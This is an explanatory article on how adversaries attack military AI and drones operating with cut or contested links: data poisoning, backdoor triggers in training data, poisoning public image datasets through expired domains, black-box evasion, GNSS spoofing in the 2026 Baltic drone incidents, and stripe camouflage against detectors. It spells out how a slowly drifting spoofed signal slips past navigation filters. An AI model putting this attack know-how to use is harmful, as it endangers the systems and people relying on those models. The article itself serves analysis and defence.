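# Attacks on the data that military and field AI depends on when connections are contested or cut: poisoning, spoofing and engineered failure

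## What a fielded AI model depends on, and what a lost connection changes

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly for narrow jobs, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, sorting intelligence reports or steering an aircraft after its radio link has failed. Such a system is built around a model, a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted, example by example, until the outputs match the answers people supplied. The model's behaviour comes from these examples rather than hand-written rules and, once it is in service, also depends on the maps, signals and images it receives. A model's data dependency is its reliance on outside data for training, for reference or as live input.

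An adversary who corrupts, fakes or withholds that data can make the system fail without using gunfire, bombs or missiles. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, developed largely around civilian software. Researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004 and neural networks that classify images by 2013. War adds a contested environment, where an adversary actively interferes with sensing, navigation or communication. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites reports that China trains soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", with techniques to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms.

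### One drone and its outside sources

A small reconnaissance drone, for example, might film a road and draw a box around every military vehicle in the picture. The software that draws the boxes, called an object detector, runs on a processor inside the drone so that it can work without a ground station. Each box depends on six kinds of outside data.

A fielded model depends first on its training images and their labels. People collect the images, draw boxes around the objects by hand and label each one, for example as a tank, truck or civilian car. Good military images are scarce. Steckler writes that the latest dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, while armed forces have nothing similar for unfamiliar battlefields. The US Army has a lot of data, but in 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin,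 its programme for supplying trusted AI, described that data as scattered and unlabelled.

Developers therefore download pretrained weights (the numbers a detector learned when someone else trained it on everyday photographs) and train them further on a smaller set of vehicle pictures, a step called fine-tuning. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes this civilian practice as now spreading to military work, because building a detector without public datasets or pretrained models takes extremely long and is sometimes impossible.

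The other four sources are part of the mission. The crew loads stored maps, usually overhead imagery, before take-off. In flight, a receiver works out the drone's position from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, and the camera supplies the live picture. The base occasionally sends model updates, which may be new weights, new maps or both.

Ukrainian investigators have found much the same list in the Russian V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches for a target and then dives on it. According to Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), it carries an Nvidia AI processor, a high-quality camera, satellite guidance, a mobile network router with a Ukrainian SIM card, and a 128-gigabyte drive. The directorate thinks the drive holds terrain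 imagery for the software to match against the camera view. The account comes from one side of the war, and its description of what the software does is partly a guess based on the parts.

Each source has weaknesses before any enemy interferes with it, and these make an attacker's job easier. Matching a camera view against stored terrain relies on finding rivers, roads and forests in both, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* warns that the result can be inaccurate at the low altitudes where small drones fly. Steckler says the best detectors small enough to run on a device in the field perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

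### Where each attack enters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard reference for classifying attacks. It sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The scheme is thorough, but *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, criticizes it for listing the same attack more than once; model poisoning has three separate identifiers. For the drone, it is simpler to sort attacks by where the false data enters.

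| Attack | Where it enters the drone's chain | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training images and labels, including data collected for retraining | Corrupts the examples so that the trained model misbehaves |
| Backdoor (or trojan) | Training data or pretrained weights, and later the camera | Plants hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears |
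| Supply-chain manipulation | Anything from a third party: datasets, weights, maps, software | Alters the product before the user receives it |
| Evasion | Camera input | Alters what reaches a finished model so that it errs, without touching its training |
| Spoofing | Satellite receiver or another sensor | Sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real |
| Engineered failure | Any of the six sources | Arranges data or conditions so that the model fails |

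The rows overlap. Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning data, and they can carry out several of the listed attacks through the supply chain.

Crude poisoning, such as a mass of wrong labels, lowers the detector's accuracy everywhere, and a developer who tests it will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find. The adversary adds a small pattern to some of the training pictures and changes their labels. Training strengthens any regularity that helps predict a label, so the detector learns to associate the pattern with the false label. It still works on ordinary pictures and passes its tests, and the error appears only when somebody later puts the pattern in front of the camera. The attacker must therefore control both the training data and the data the model receives in use. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other type of attack in the literature requires both. Liezenga and colleagues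 argue that a printed patch on a vehicle or building could put the pattern in front of the camera in war, but they think it improbable that an enemy could inject noise directly into the images of a well-defended military system.

Supply-chain manipulation matters because corruption can pass from one model to the next. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued with Australian, British and New Zealand partners, warns that bad data compromises the models trained on it and any models built on them. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls the pictures it supplies. The agencies put the cost of effectively poisoning one such collection, COYO-700M, at as little as $60. A drone developer who has never opened the collection could still inherit the damage through pretrained weights.

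Jamming only drowns out the real signals, so the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. A spoofed receiver instead reports a wrong position as if it were right.

Engineered failure is the broadest of the terms and includes pushing a model outside the range of its training. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains why this can work. Developers train these systems instead of programming them, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions that the training did not cover. If every tank in the drone's training set stands on a summer road, a commander who parks tanks under snow-covered netting has engineered a failure without writing any code, using a method that differs little from ordinary camouflage.

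In *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), published on the Australian defence site The Forge, Shaza Arif lists sensors, communication links and the places where people store and label data as points an attacker may target. Most of these lie outside the model, so testing the model alone leaves much of the system unexamined. For this reason, the US programme SABER tests whole vehicles by attacking them.

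### What the attacker knows and can reach

The danger of these attacks depends on the attacker's access. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Its entry *AI Model Access* describes a range from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the model collects data.

An attacker with the most access has the model itself, including its architecture, weights and list of object classes. Researchers call this white-box access and often assume it in tests because it shows the worst case. According to MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* entry, someone with a copy can prepare and check an attack offline, where defenders have little chance of noticing. This level of access is more plausible for a model on a drone than for one in a guarded data centre, because drones crash and the enemy picks them up. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert, has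 inspected V2Us recovered in Ukraine. A recovered processor gives an attacker a starting point, though encryption may still protect the weights.

An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the model's answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool a classifier this way, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An enemy has no obvious way to send a thousand test pictures to a reconnaissance drone. The risk is greater when the same model is also available through a commercial service, because systems that rely on the same model share its vulnerabilities, as MITRE notes in its *AI Model Inference API Access* entry.

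The weakest attacker controls only the physical scene. They can paint, cover or rearrange what the drone films, but their only feedback may be where the next shell lands. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* entry still describes this as a working route, because changing the scene changes the data. Attackers usually make up for the missing knowledge through transfer. They train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and rely on the fact that different models tend to make similar mistakes. The attack must then work at different distances, at different angles and in different light.

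Many real cases fall between these levels, and researchers call them gray-box attacks. If the drone's developer fine-tuned a public detector, the enemy can download the original and will know the architecture, but not the fine-tuned weights.

### Three measures, with numbers

Studies of poisoning mostly rest on three figures. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. Performance on clean data shows how well the model still works when nobody is attacking it; for detectors Liezenga and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported vehicles that are correct) with recall (the share of real vehicles the detector finds):

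F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the drone's developer trains a detector on 10,000 pictures, 300 of which an adversary has altered. The poisoning rate is 3 percent. Testers then show the detector 200 pictures of tanks that carry the trigger, and it labels 150 of them "truck", as the adversary intended. The attack success rate is 75 percent. On unaltered pictures containing 100 vehicles, the detector reports 95 vehicles, and 90 of those reports are correct. Precision is 90 ÷ 95, or about 0.95, recall is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.90, and F1 is about 0.92. If a clean version would have had an F1 of 0.93, an acceptance test is unlikely to catch the difference.

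The testers should also run the same 200 tank pictures without the trigger, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that the trigger caused the errors. If the detector now calls 10 of them trucks, the trigger accounts for nearly all of the effect. If it calls 140 of them trucks, the poisoning has produced a detector that confuses tanks with trucks even without the trigger, which should show in its F1 score. Liezenga and colleagues had this problem in their own experiment, where the detectors often misread clean images as frequently as patched ones.

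### Why an attack can look like bad weather

Models also fail with no enemy involved. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Accuracy drops when snow falls, a new type of truck enters service or dust settles on the lens. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The institute mentions the footage alongside reported glitches in the drone's autonomous targeting mode, but an operator watching it could just as easily suspect a decoy or a printed pattern.

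According to a rule of thumb from NSA, CISA and FBI, gradual change suggests natural drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests that someone is trying to compromise the model. The rule suits an office system with steady inputs better than a drone, because flying from farmland into a burning town abruptly changes what the drone sees, and a patient adversary can poison data slowly. The rule also requires continuous monitoring of accuracy, which is possible only if someone knows the right answers.

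The field lacks those answers. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that true labels often arrive late or never, so operators watch for changes in the input data instead. The same change can come from a real change in the world or from a fault in the data pipeline, and detecting it does not show how much it hurts the model. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. Some attacks leave no detectable change in the inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who change how they commit fraud but keep the statistical profile of normal transactions, which a monitor that watches only inputs would miss.

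Laboratory results are more encouraging. *USAD* (2026) compares batches of incoming images with a clean reference set. In one test, the harmless batches came from a newer collection of photographs of the same everyday objects, and the attacked batches were altered with a standard pixel-level evasion method. One of the paper's statistics flagged every attacked batch and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the harmless ones. With false alarms held to 1 percent, it still caught almost all the attacks. But the test used whole batches and trusted reference images. A drone that passes one patched vehicle may have a few odd frames among thousands of normal ones, and the people and records that could explain them are at the other end of a radio link.

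### What a lost link takes away, and what it closes off

Military planners refer to poor connectivity as DDIL, which stands for denied, degraded, intermittent or limited communications. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Daniels (2026) lists jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as possible causes. He argues that the US military should presume that most of its future operations will have poor or no connectivity. This is an analyst's planning assumption, made with retired senior officers as advisers, and the published summary gives no probability for it. Companies including the defence contractor Leidos supported the report, though the Council states that it kept control of the content. Evidence from Ukraine gives the assumption some support. Steckler describes a growing number of drones there that trail fibre-optic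 cable because electronic warfare can cut the radio link between drone and pilot.

When the reconnaissance drone loses its link, its reports can no longer be checked against outside sources. A connected ground station can compare the drone's reported position with a radar track, or a tank it reports with another aircraft's imagery. An isolated drone has only its own sensors and whatever the crew loaded before take-off. The Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, tells project teams to keep testing systems after deployment, ensure that data inputs remain valid and secure, and watch continuously for drift. Without a connection, the team can't monitor the drone remotely because it receives no data to examine.

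A lost connection also removes remote human review. Waymo still uses remote staff in the United States and the Philippines to guide its cars through difficult situations, even on roads the company already knows, but a drone with no link cannot get that help. When the link does hold, human review gives up some of the speed that made AI attractive, as Arif observes. The most serious loss may be the ability to repair the model. If engineers at the base discover a backdoor in the detector's weights, they cannot recall or replace the model on a unit that is out of contact, so the unit keeps flying with a model they know is bad.

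Isolation also limits the attacker, who cannot push a false update or query the model without a connection. Steckler argues that a drone able to navigate without GPS and make decisions on board, without reporting to a pilot, would be far less susceptible to jamming and spoofing. He cites a March 2025 estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the precision of the strikes remains low.

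Losing the connection protects only against attacks that need one. A drone already carries the effects of poisoned training images, a backdoor in the weights or an altered map when it takes off, and its camera still records whatever the enemy has placed in front of it. An intermittent link may be worse in one respect than no link, because updates arrive in short windows that leave little time to check them. A drone that has lost contact with its operator may also still receive one outside signal, the satellite broadcast that gives its position, which an adversary with a transmitter can imitate.

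## False satellite positions: drones diverted over the Baltic

Ukraine attacks ports and refineries in northern Russia with long-range drones, and in the spring of 2026 several came down in NATO countries instead. C4ISRNet (2026) traces the Baltic crashes back to March, when one drone hit a power plant chimney. On 7 May, drones flying towards Russia's Baltic ports crossed into Latvia and struck an oil depot in Rēzekne. Reuters' *Latvian defence minister resigns after Ukrainian drones hit oil tanks* (2026) counts two drones, while European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026) counts three, two of which hit the depot. The depot was empty and nobody was hurt, but the defence minister resigned three days later and the government then fell. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed the drones were Ukrainian and said Russian electronic warfare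 had deliberately diverted them.

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another drone over Estonia. It was the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). The Estonian forces reported heavy Russian electronic warfare, including spoofing and jamming (The Aviationist, *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace*, 2026). Ukraine apologised, and its foreign ministry spokesperson, Heorhii Tykhyi, wrote on X that Moscow redirects the drones "on purpose" (European Pravda, *Ukraine apologises over drone incidents in Estonia*, 2026).

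The next day an alert sent people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, into shelters and closed the airport. Livingstone also attributes this to Russian interference, but the evidence is weaker than in Latvia or Estonia. Bajarūnas, in *Hybrid and kinetic threats posed by drones in Lithuania*, describes an unidentified object approaching from the direction of Belarus but does not say that anyone established where it came from.

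### How a receiver finds its position and how a false signal captures it

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the exact time. A receiver compares the time stamped on the signal with the time on its own clock, multiplies the difference by the speed of light and gets a distance. Because the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, every distance is wrong by the same amount:

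measured distance to satellite *i* = true distance to satellite *i* + (speed of light × clock error)

The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. (A cybersecurity expert told The Insider the number is three, which leaves out the clock error.) A signal that seems to arrive just one microsecond late adds 300 metres to the calculated distance from the satellite.

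Spoofing works because civilian satellite signals follow a published format and mostly carry no proof of origin. A receiver finds each satellite by searching the radio noise for a known pattern, and it tends to lock on to the strongest match. The real signals are faint because they come from more than 20,000 kilometres up. A transmitter 100 kilometres away is about 200 times closer, and since power falls with the square of distance, its signal would arrive roughly 40,000 times as strong at the same transmitting power. In practice, a fake signal slightly stronger than the real one is enough. Spoofing can even happen by accident. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a 2017 navigation conference in Portland where phones within about 10 metres of an improperly sealed signal simulator locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time.

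The same arithmetic explains why ships in different places in the Baltic often report exactly the same false position. When one antenna sends all the forged signals, they travel the same distance to a given ship, which adds the same delay to every measurement. The receiver treats that delay as an error in its own clock and calculates the position the spoofer chose, wherever the ship is.

The receiver calculates its position with equations that engineers wrote, not with a learned model, so better training data would not stop it from accepting a forged signal. Autonomous software that relies on the receiver will then use the wrong position. If the reconnaissance drone from the previous section has a spoofed position, its detector may still draw a perfect box around a tank, but the drone will report the tank in the wrong village. Its route planner will also work correctly, but it will plan from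 the false position.

Claims of drone spoofing predate the Baltic case. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 stealth drone, and an Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut its control link and fed it false GPS positions until it landed there. US officials blamed a malfunction, and Iran never published data to settle the matter. In June 2012, at White Sands in New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend until a safety pilot took over. That drone used unencrypted civilian GPS, so the test did not confirm Iran's claim about a military aircraft.

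### What Lithuania counted

Most reporting on the 2026 incidents relies on figures from one official. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He said they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 kilometres away but, according to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), did not explain how the regulator measured that range. Russia denies interfering with satellite navigation and calls such accusations a Western smear.

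Other documents give similar numbers for slightly different things. The Council of the EU's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) jamming and spoofing* (2025), a note that ten EU states submitted in December 2025, reports that the regulator detected five "interference sources" in the Kaliningrad region in March 2025 and 31 by October. The term covers jammers as well as spoofers. BNS's *GPS jamming incidents reported by pilots continue in Lithuania, regulator says* (2026) reports more cautiously that more than 30 sources "may have been operating" in Kaliningrad and the Baltic Sea during 2025. These figures only weakly confirm one another because they all come from the same regulator. Neither Reuters nor the ten-state note explains how the regulator tells one transmitter from another.

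The regulator's count of sources is also a poor guide to how much disruption aircraft suffer. Pilots in Lithuania reported 1,022 disruptions in June 2025, up from 46 in June 2024, according to Euronews (2025). By December the monthly figure had fallen to 122, according to BNS, even though the count had risen in the meantime. Pilot reports are incomplete, and Russia can presumably leave transmitters switched off.

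Measurements at sea give better evidence that the spoofing is real. GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University's *GNSS Interference Monitoring in the Baltic Sea* (2025) reports data from a detector on a ship that sailed from Gdańsk to waters 55–60 kilometres off the Kaliningrad coast. From late June to the end of July 2025, the detector recorded more than four days of GPS spoofing and found satellite navigation free of interference only 83.2 percent of the time. The worst period was in early July, with about 30 hours of interference within 48. The report's summary dates this period to early June, before the measurements began. Recorded interference fell sharply from August, mostly because the ship stayed in port, where the interfering signals were much weaker. GPSPATRON sells interference detectors and so has an interest in the result, though its university partner does not.

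Finding the transmitters took longer. The Maritime Executive (2025) reported in March that an earlier study from the Gdynia coast had found only jamming and attributed it to ships, not to a fixed source in Kaliningrad. Researchers then set up several receivers around the Gulf of Gdańsk and compared when each one picked up the same signal to narrow down where it came from. They traced jamming on 29 March 2025 to Baltiysk, a port in Kaliningrad (GPS World, *Research exposes Russia as jamming culprit*). Gattis et al. used the same method to locate a spoofer, which made receivers appear to move in circles, and a separate jammer between April and June.

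### Could Kaliningrad's antennas have diverted the drones?

The 450-kilometre range is plausible for airliners. Radio signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits a ground transmitter's range. A standard approximation for this limit, in kilometres, is 4.1 times the square root of the receiver's height in metres. At 12,000 metres, a high cruising altitude for an airliner, the limit is about 450 kilometres. At 500 metres it is about 90, plus perhaps 20 or 30 if the transmitter is on a tall mast.

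Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so antennas in Kaliningrad could have reached the drones there only if they were flying several kilometres up, which is unusual for attack drones trying to avoid radar. Livingstone's account, in which transmitters in Kaliningrad seize the drones in flight, is therefore doubtful for the Latvian case. Transmitters further east are better candidates. The ten-state note, citing Estonia's regulator, mentions a similar build-up in the Leningrad region. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which searches ship-position data for impossible jumps, found many around both St Petersburg and Kaliningrad on 9–11 January 2026. Some ships near Kronstadt, just outside St Petersburg, appeared to jump about 50 kilometres north or south.

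Ukraine's claim that Russia diverts the drones into NATO territory on purpose is harder to support. Pushing a drone off course is much easier than choosing where it lands, because a spoofer who wants to steer it must know where it really is and where it is trying to go. A transmitter that gives every receiver in the area the same false position cannot steer each drone separately. According to BNS's summary of Lithuania's threat assessment, the systems in Kaliningrad mainly protect Russian military sites and critical infrastructure. If so, a drone crossing into Latvia may be a side effect that suits Moscow. Humphreys disagrees about the purpose, arguing in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) that interference so far from the front is more likely offensive. Whether the interference would legally count as an attack is a separate dispute.

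### Why a gradual error is harder to reject than a jump

A drone's navigation software usually runs a Kalman filter, which combines each new satellite fix with a prediction instead of accepting the fix outright. The filter predicts the drone's current position from its last estimate of position and speed, then measures the gap between the prediction and the fix. If the gap is too large, it can reject the fix. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix, with a larger step when it rates the fix as more reliable than the prediction. It repeats this with each new fix.

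*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) used this test to look for spoofing in the recorded tracks of more than 367,000 ships. The filter predicts each position as if the ship had kept its speed and heading since the last report, and flags any reported position more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. It also flags positions on land and speeds above 60 knots. A distance limit below 5 kilometres would have caught smaller deviations but raised many more false alarms, because harmless errors can reach hundreds of metres. The study found 31 persistent trouble spots worldwide, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was at the place in the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground five months later.

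A spoofer can stay under any such limit by shifting the false position slowly. Suppose the drone's filter gets a fix every second and rejects those more than 50 metres from its prediction. It would reject a sudden jump of 5 kilometres, but it accepts a false signal that starts at the true position and drifts sideways by 1 metre per second. The filter moves its estimate to follow each fix, so the next prediction starts from a slightly wrong position, and its predictions soon include the sideways motion. After half an hour, the drone is 1.8 kilometres from its estimated position, and the filter has accepted every fix.

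Accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, should show that the drone never started moving sideways. But if the false drift builds up over 100 seconds, the implied acceleration is only 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity. A cheap accelerometer can be wrong by that much, and many filters will treat the mismatch as sensor error and correct for it instead of rejecting the satellite data. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) cites recent research on slowly varying signals designed to evade systems that closely combine satellite and inertial data.

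The spoofing in the Baltic was cruder than this. In one case GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University describe, a ship in port at Gdynia appeared to jump more than 150 kilometres and then move in a circle. They argue that a smooth circle is physically plausible to a navigation filter, which may be true, but the jump before it was not. The forged distances were also highly inconsistent, which a receiver that compared them could have detected. Simultaneous jamming may have made the filter more likely to accept the jump, because the longer a filter goes without fixes, the less certain its prediction becomes and the larger the gap it has to allow between that prediction and the next fix. Raymaker and colleagues restart their filter when a ship has been silent for more than seven minutes.

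### Flying without satellites

If a drone rejects the satellite signal, it can continue on inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure its acceleration and gyroscopes its rotation, and the computer adds these up to work out speed and then position. Nobody can spoof this by radio because it uses no outside signal after take-off. The weakness is that errors add up too. A constant error in the accelerometer, called a bias, becomes a growing error in speed and an even faster-growing error in position:

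position error ≈ ½ × bias × time²

An accelerometer bias of 0.001 g, or 0.0098 metres per second squared, produces a position error of about 18 metres after one minute. After ten minutes (600 seconds), the error is ½ × 0.0098 × 360,000, or about 1.8 kilometres. A sensor with a tenth of the bias would still be off by about 180 metres, which is too far to hit a particular fuel tank. Gyroscope errors increase the error further, because if the drone's estimate of which way is down is wrong, its navigation system counts part of gravity as acceleration.

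Inertial drift might also explain why the drones strayed. Drones heading for Russia's Baltic ports pass close to Latvia and Estonia, and if jamming forced one to rely on poor inertial sensors, it might drift across the border without any false signal. Western officials had blamed earlier incidents on likely jamming, not spoofing, according to an AP report in Newsday (2026). Sybiha said investigations had found that the drones were deliberately diverted, but the statement quoted by Brussels Signal (2026) includes no flight data. The navigation log from a recovered drone could show whether it was jammed or spoofed, because a jammed receiver usually reports no position.

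### Authentication, antennas and cross-checks

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has a free service that lets receivers check whether navigation messages came from its satellites. The service, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), became operational in July 2025. Each satellite sends a short cryptographic tag with its data and, a little later, the key used to make the tag. The receiver then checks the tag and confirms that the key belongs to a chain it already trusts. A spoofer cannot produce the right tag in time because the key is still secret when the tag is sent. The receiver needs a trusted starting key and the approximate time from another source, so a crew should load both before take-off.

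OSNMA authenticates the message but not its arrival time, which receivers use to calculate position. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* points out that an adversary can still record genuine signals and replay them with a delay, and that the vast majority of receivers do not yet support authentication. Near Kaliningrad, GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University found that the interference forged GPS signals while jamming Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. A receiver that accepted only authenticated Galileo data would have rejected the false position but would have had no satellite position to replace it.

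Directional antennas suppress forged and jamming signals according to the direction they come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a ground transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction, usually near the horizon. An array of several small antennas can detect that direction and reduce its sensitivity there. An array with four elements can usually suppress three directions, so several transmitters in different places may overwhelm it. The shipborne study found evidence of such a network of transmitters, with four types of signal that started and stopped together. Larger arrays can handle more transmitters, but they cost more and their extra weight is hard for a small drone to carry.

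Cross-checks between sensors are cheaper. The drone can compare its satellite position with its inertial estimate, and its satellite altitude with air pressure. Comparing GPS with Galileo would also help, but jamming the other satellite systems prevents this check. Airliners have a stronger fallback in ground-based radio beacons, which is one reason the interference has caused so few serious accidents in the air. Raymaker and colleagues looked for many ships whose reported positions jumped at the same time, which distinguishes regional spoofing from one ship's broken transmitter. A group of drones could make the same comparison, but only if they can still communicate with one another.

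Brussels Signal reports that Estonia has advised Kyiv to consider remotely detonating drones that stray into EU territory. Operators would need a working link to a drone deep inside Russian jamming. They would also need to know that the drone had strayed, but a spoofed drone's position data shows it on course. An onboard rule to destroy the drone whenever its position looked wrong would be no safer, because a false position could trigger the detonation.

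### Navigating by camera

Visual navigation uses images of the ground instead of satellite signals. Before take-off, the crew loads overhead imagery in which every point has known coordinates. In flight, a learned model converts the camera view into numerical features that should stay the same when the light, season or viewing angle changes. The software searches the stored imagery for the place with the most similar features, matches points such as road junctions and roof corners, and calculates the camera's position. A navigation filter can then use this position in place of a satellite fix to stop the inertial error from growing.

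Published accuracy is good under favourable conditions. In March 2025 Maxar, an American satellite imagery company, introduced software that matches a drone's camera view to its 3D terrain data. Maxar, which also sells the terrain data, said the position error in its demonstrations was below 7 metres, including at night and as low as 120 metres above the ground. The same year, researchers at the University of Surrey reported that their system for locating street-level photographs against satellite images had cut the typical error from 734 metres to about 22. They tested it on city streets, which have many distinctive corners and buildings, and not from the air over fields or forest. Neither result measures how the system performs when someone is trying to deceive it.

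Either error would be far smaller than the 1.8 kilometres that the cheap accelerometer builds up in ten minutes. But a drone that navigates this way depends on stored imagery and a matching model instead of satellite signals, and both can fail without radio interference. Snow, floods and shelling make the imagery out of date. Over open water, including most of the Baltic Sea, there is almost nothing to match. An adversary who altered the imagery before delivery could shift the drone's estimated position without transmitting anything. The matching model, unlike the satellite receiver, is learned, so poisoned training data might make it fail over terrain the adversary chose.

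Spoofing can also mislead drones that navigate by matching camera images to a stored map. To save time, many of these systems search only the part of the map near the drone's last known position. If that position came from a spoofed satellite fix, the software searches the wrong area and may return the best match it finds there. Developers can reduce the risk by starting from the known launch point, widening the search as the inertial error grows, and letting the system report that it has found no match. If the Russian V2U carries terrain imagery, it could compare the position estimated from its camera with the satellite fix. When the two disagree, its software has to choose which to use, and the camera estimate depends on ground that an enemy can cover, repaint or fill with decoys.

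## Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns against onboard vision

Jamming is usually strongest near the target, and a drone that descends to attack can also lose its radio link behind a hill or a row of buildings. Ukrainian developers therefore put the software that steers the final approach on the drone itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test, in a field outside Kyiv, of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres. The pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, waited for the software to lock onto it and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew to the car by itself. Its maker, The Fourth Law, trains the software to recognise targets using hours of combat footage. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the drone.

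Camouflage hinders software more in finding a target than in following one. Software that follows a target compares each new frame with the object the pilot has marked, so it can stay on a strangely painted truck without recognising it as a truck. Software that searches a road must recognise targets from what it learned in training. A Ukrainian ministry quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that analyse live video to identify military equipment during the final approach. Ukraine uses the US-made Hornet against trucks far behind the front. Its operator can reportedly pick an object that the software may have flagged, which the drone then attacks without further steering.

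Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets with no operator. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops battlefield technology, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Most battlefield drones still have a remote pilot, according to Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026).

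### What the Ukrainian figures measure

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. This is the best-known success figure, and Steckler cites it. But it compares autonomous drones with drones that a pilot steers all the way, many of which fail because of jamming or an inexperienced pilot, so it can't show how often the software recognises the right object. Breaking Defense (2025) adds that Ukraine retrained publicly available models on its own frontline data.

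CSIS also reports that recognition now works at 1 kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. But a drone pilot with Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. The Fourth Law's software followed a moving car, but on a test site the company had chosen.

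Ukraine has not disclosed how often it retrains its models. CSIS says the models need continuous updates with real-world data as the enemy changes its methods. Brave1's spokesperson said Ukraine was "continuously adapting" to new Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics.

### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

A detector gives each possible object a score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports only objects that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a truck that normally scores 0.9 goes unreported when something lowers its score to 0.4. New paint, a cover or smoke that was absent from the training images can lower the score. This method, engineered distribution shift, requires no knowledge of the model.

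Russia appears to be trying this with paint. Pictures that spread around the end of May 2026 show Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green bodies, wheels and tyres. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares them with the "dazzle" patterns that British warships wore in the First World War to confuse submarine crews. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that such patterns would affect a detector that had never been trained on them. Forest green and the "Z" symbol are obvious cues for a Russian truck, and stripes remove some of them. Todd Humphreys, whose team spoofed the helicopter drone at White Sands, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise.

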